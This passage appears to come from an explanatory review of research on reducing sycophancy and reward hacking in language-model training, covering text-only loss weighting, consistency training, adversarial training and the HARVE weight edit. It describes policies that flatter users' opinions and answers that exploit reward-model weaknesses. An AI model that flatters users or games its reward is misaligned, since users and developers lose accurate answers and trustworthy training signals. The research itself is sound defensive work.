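The weight is 0.8 if the text-only loss is 2.0 and the main loss is 0.5, but 0.2 if they are 0.1 and 0.4. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons that can't be decided from the text alone. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on new collections but fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank in every case.

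Using the ordinary reward models to choose answers could make results worse. On one benchmark, picking the best of 64 answers with the ordinary model trained on POVID scored 69.6, compared with 73.3 without selection. With the new weights, the score was 73.8.

### Training the policy to answer consistently

Even a perfect reward model leaves the user's opinion in front of the policy. Consistency training works on the policy itself. The developer asks a question without any opinion and records the model's answer y. She then adds an opinion to the question and trains the model to give the same answer, by minimising

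−ln π(y | question with opinion)

where π is the probability the policy gives to that answer. Nobody needs to know whether y is correct. That makes the method cheap, but it also means that a model with a wrong answer learns to stick to it, and a model that, like Hans, has no answer of its own has nothing worth preserving.

In 2024, James Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same reasoning whether or not the prompt suggested an answer, then tested it on nine kinds of misleading cue. Biased reasoning caused by suggested answers fell by 86% on types of question that the training had not included. Biased reasoning caused by the other kinds of cue, which the training had not included either, fell by an average of 37%. In 2025, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this method with a version that keeps the model's internal activity the same, rather than its answers.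 Both reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally well.

However, learning to ignore users' opinions makes the model less accurate where users are right more often than it is. Ideally the model would ignore a bare opinion and still use a reason or a measurement, but users often give an opinion and the evidence for it in the same sentence.

### Cues that nobody has named

The main objection to all this work is that researchers can't vary or penalise a cue they haven't noticed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance. Li and colleagues doubt that careful data collection could solve the problem, because large, varied datasets contain shortcuts that people may be unable to see.

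The trials differ in how far they address this:

| Method | What the designers specified | Test on a cue they had not specified | Was the cue reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reward model | Anything that doesn't depend on the question | Planted phrase, which it chose less often | No |
| ODIN | Length | None possible, since it needs a named cue | – |
| CausalRM | No particular cue | Planted phrase, which cost 1.7 points | No |
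| PRISM | Length, tone, sycophancy and others | Formatting in RM-Bench, with 46.9% on hard pairs | Yes |
| Text-only weighting | Anything the text alone gives away | New collections, with a gain of 10.4 points | In some pairs |

In the two trials with a planted phrase, the researchers chose the cue themselves but gave the method no information about it. The cue was a short, fixed phrase at the start of the answer, which is probably much easier to separate from quality than a confident tone is.

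One reply to the objection is to specify a class of cues instead of a single one. The text-only model covers every shortcut in the text, including those nobody has thought of, because its designers knew only that the picture ought to matter. Liu and colleagues' borrowed answers cover cues that don't depend on the question. But a class also has limits, and this one leaves out agreement with the user, which depends on the question.

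Developers can also search for cues automatically. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) generated answers that exploit a reward model's weaknesses and added them to its training data. This made reward models harder to exploit and improved the policies trained on them. Developers don't have to identify the weakness first, but they need a way to confirm that the high-scoring answers are actually bad. If the reward model and the judge used to check its scores both favor jargon, the search will miss that cue. Averaging several reward models has a similar limit, because models trained on the same ratings can all learn the same cue. Earlier studies found that averaging slows reward hacking without preventing it.

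A third reply is that training against one cue may also weaken the effect of others. The best evidence is the 37% fall in Chua and colleagues' experiment, but most of the other cues' effect remained, and the experiment concerned a policy's reasoning rather than a reward model's scores.

Finally, developers can make a cue easier to fix once someone finds it. A reward model's last step multiplies its internal activity by a list of weights to produce a score. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good and exploitative answers to find the directions in that activity that separate the two, then removes the matching part of the weights without retraining. Its test set has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit. All the examples have to come from exploits that people have already recognised. The edit improved resistance to these exploits in trials on eight reward models and largely preserved their general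 accuracy.
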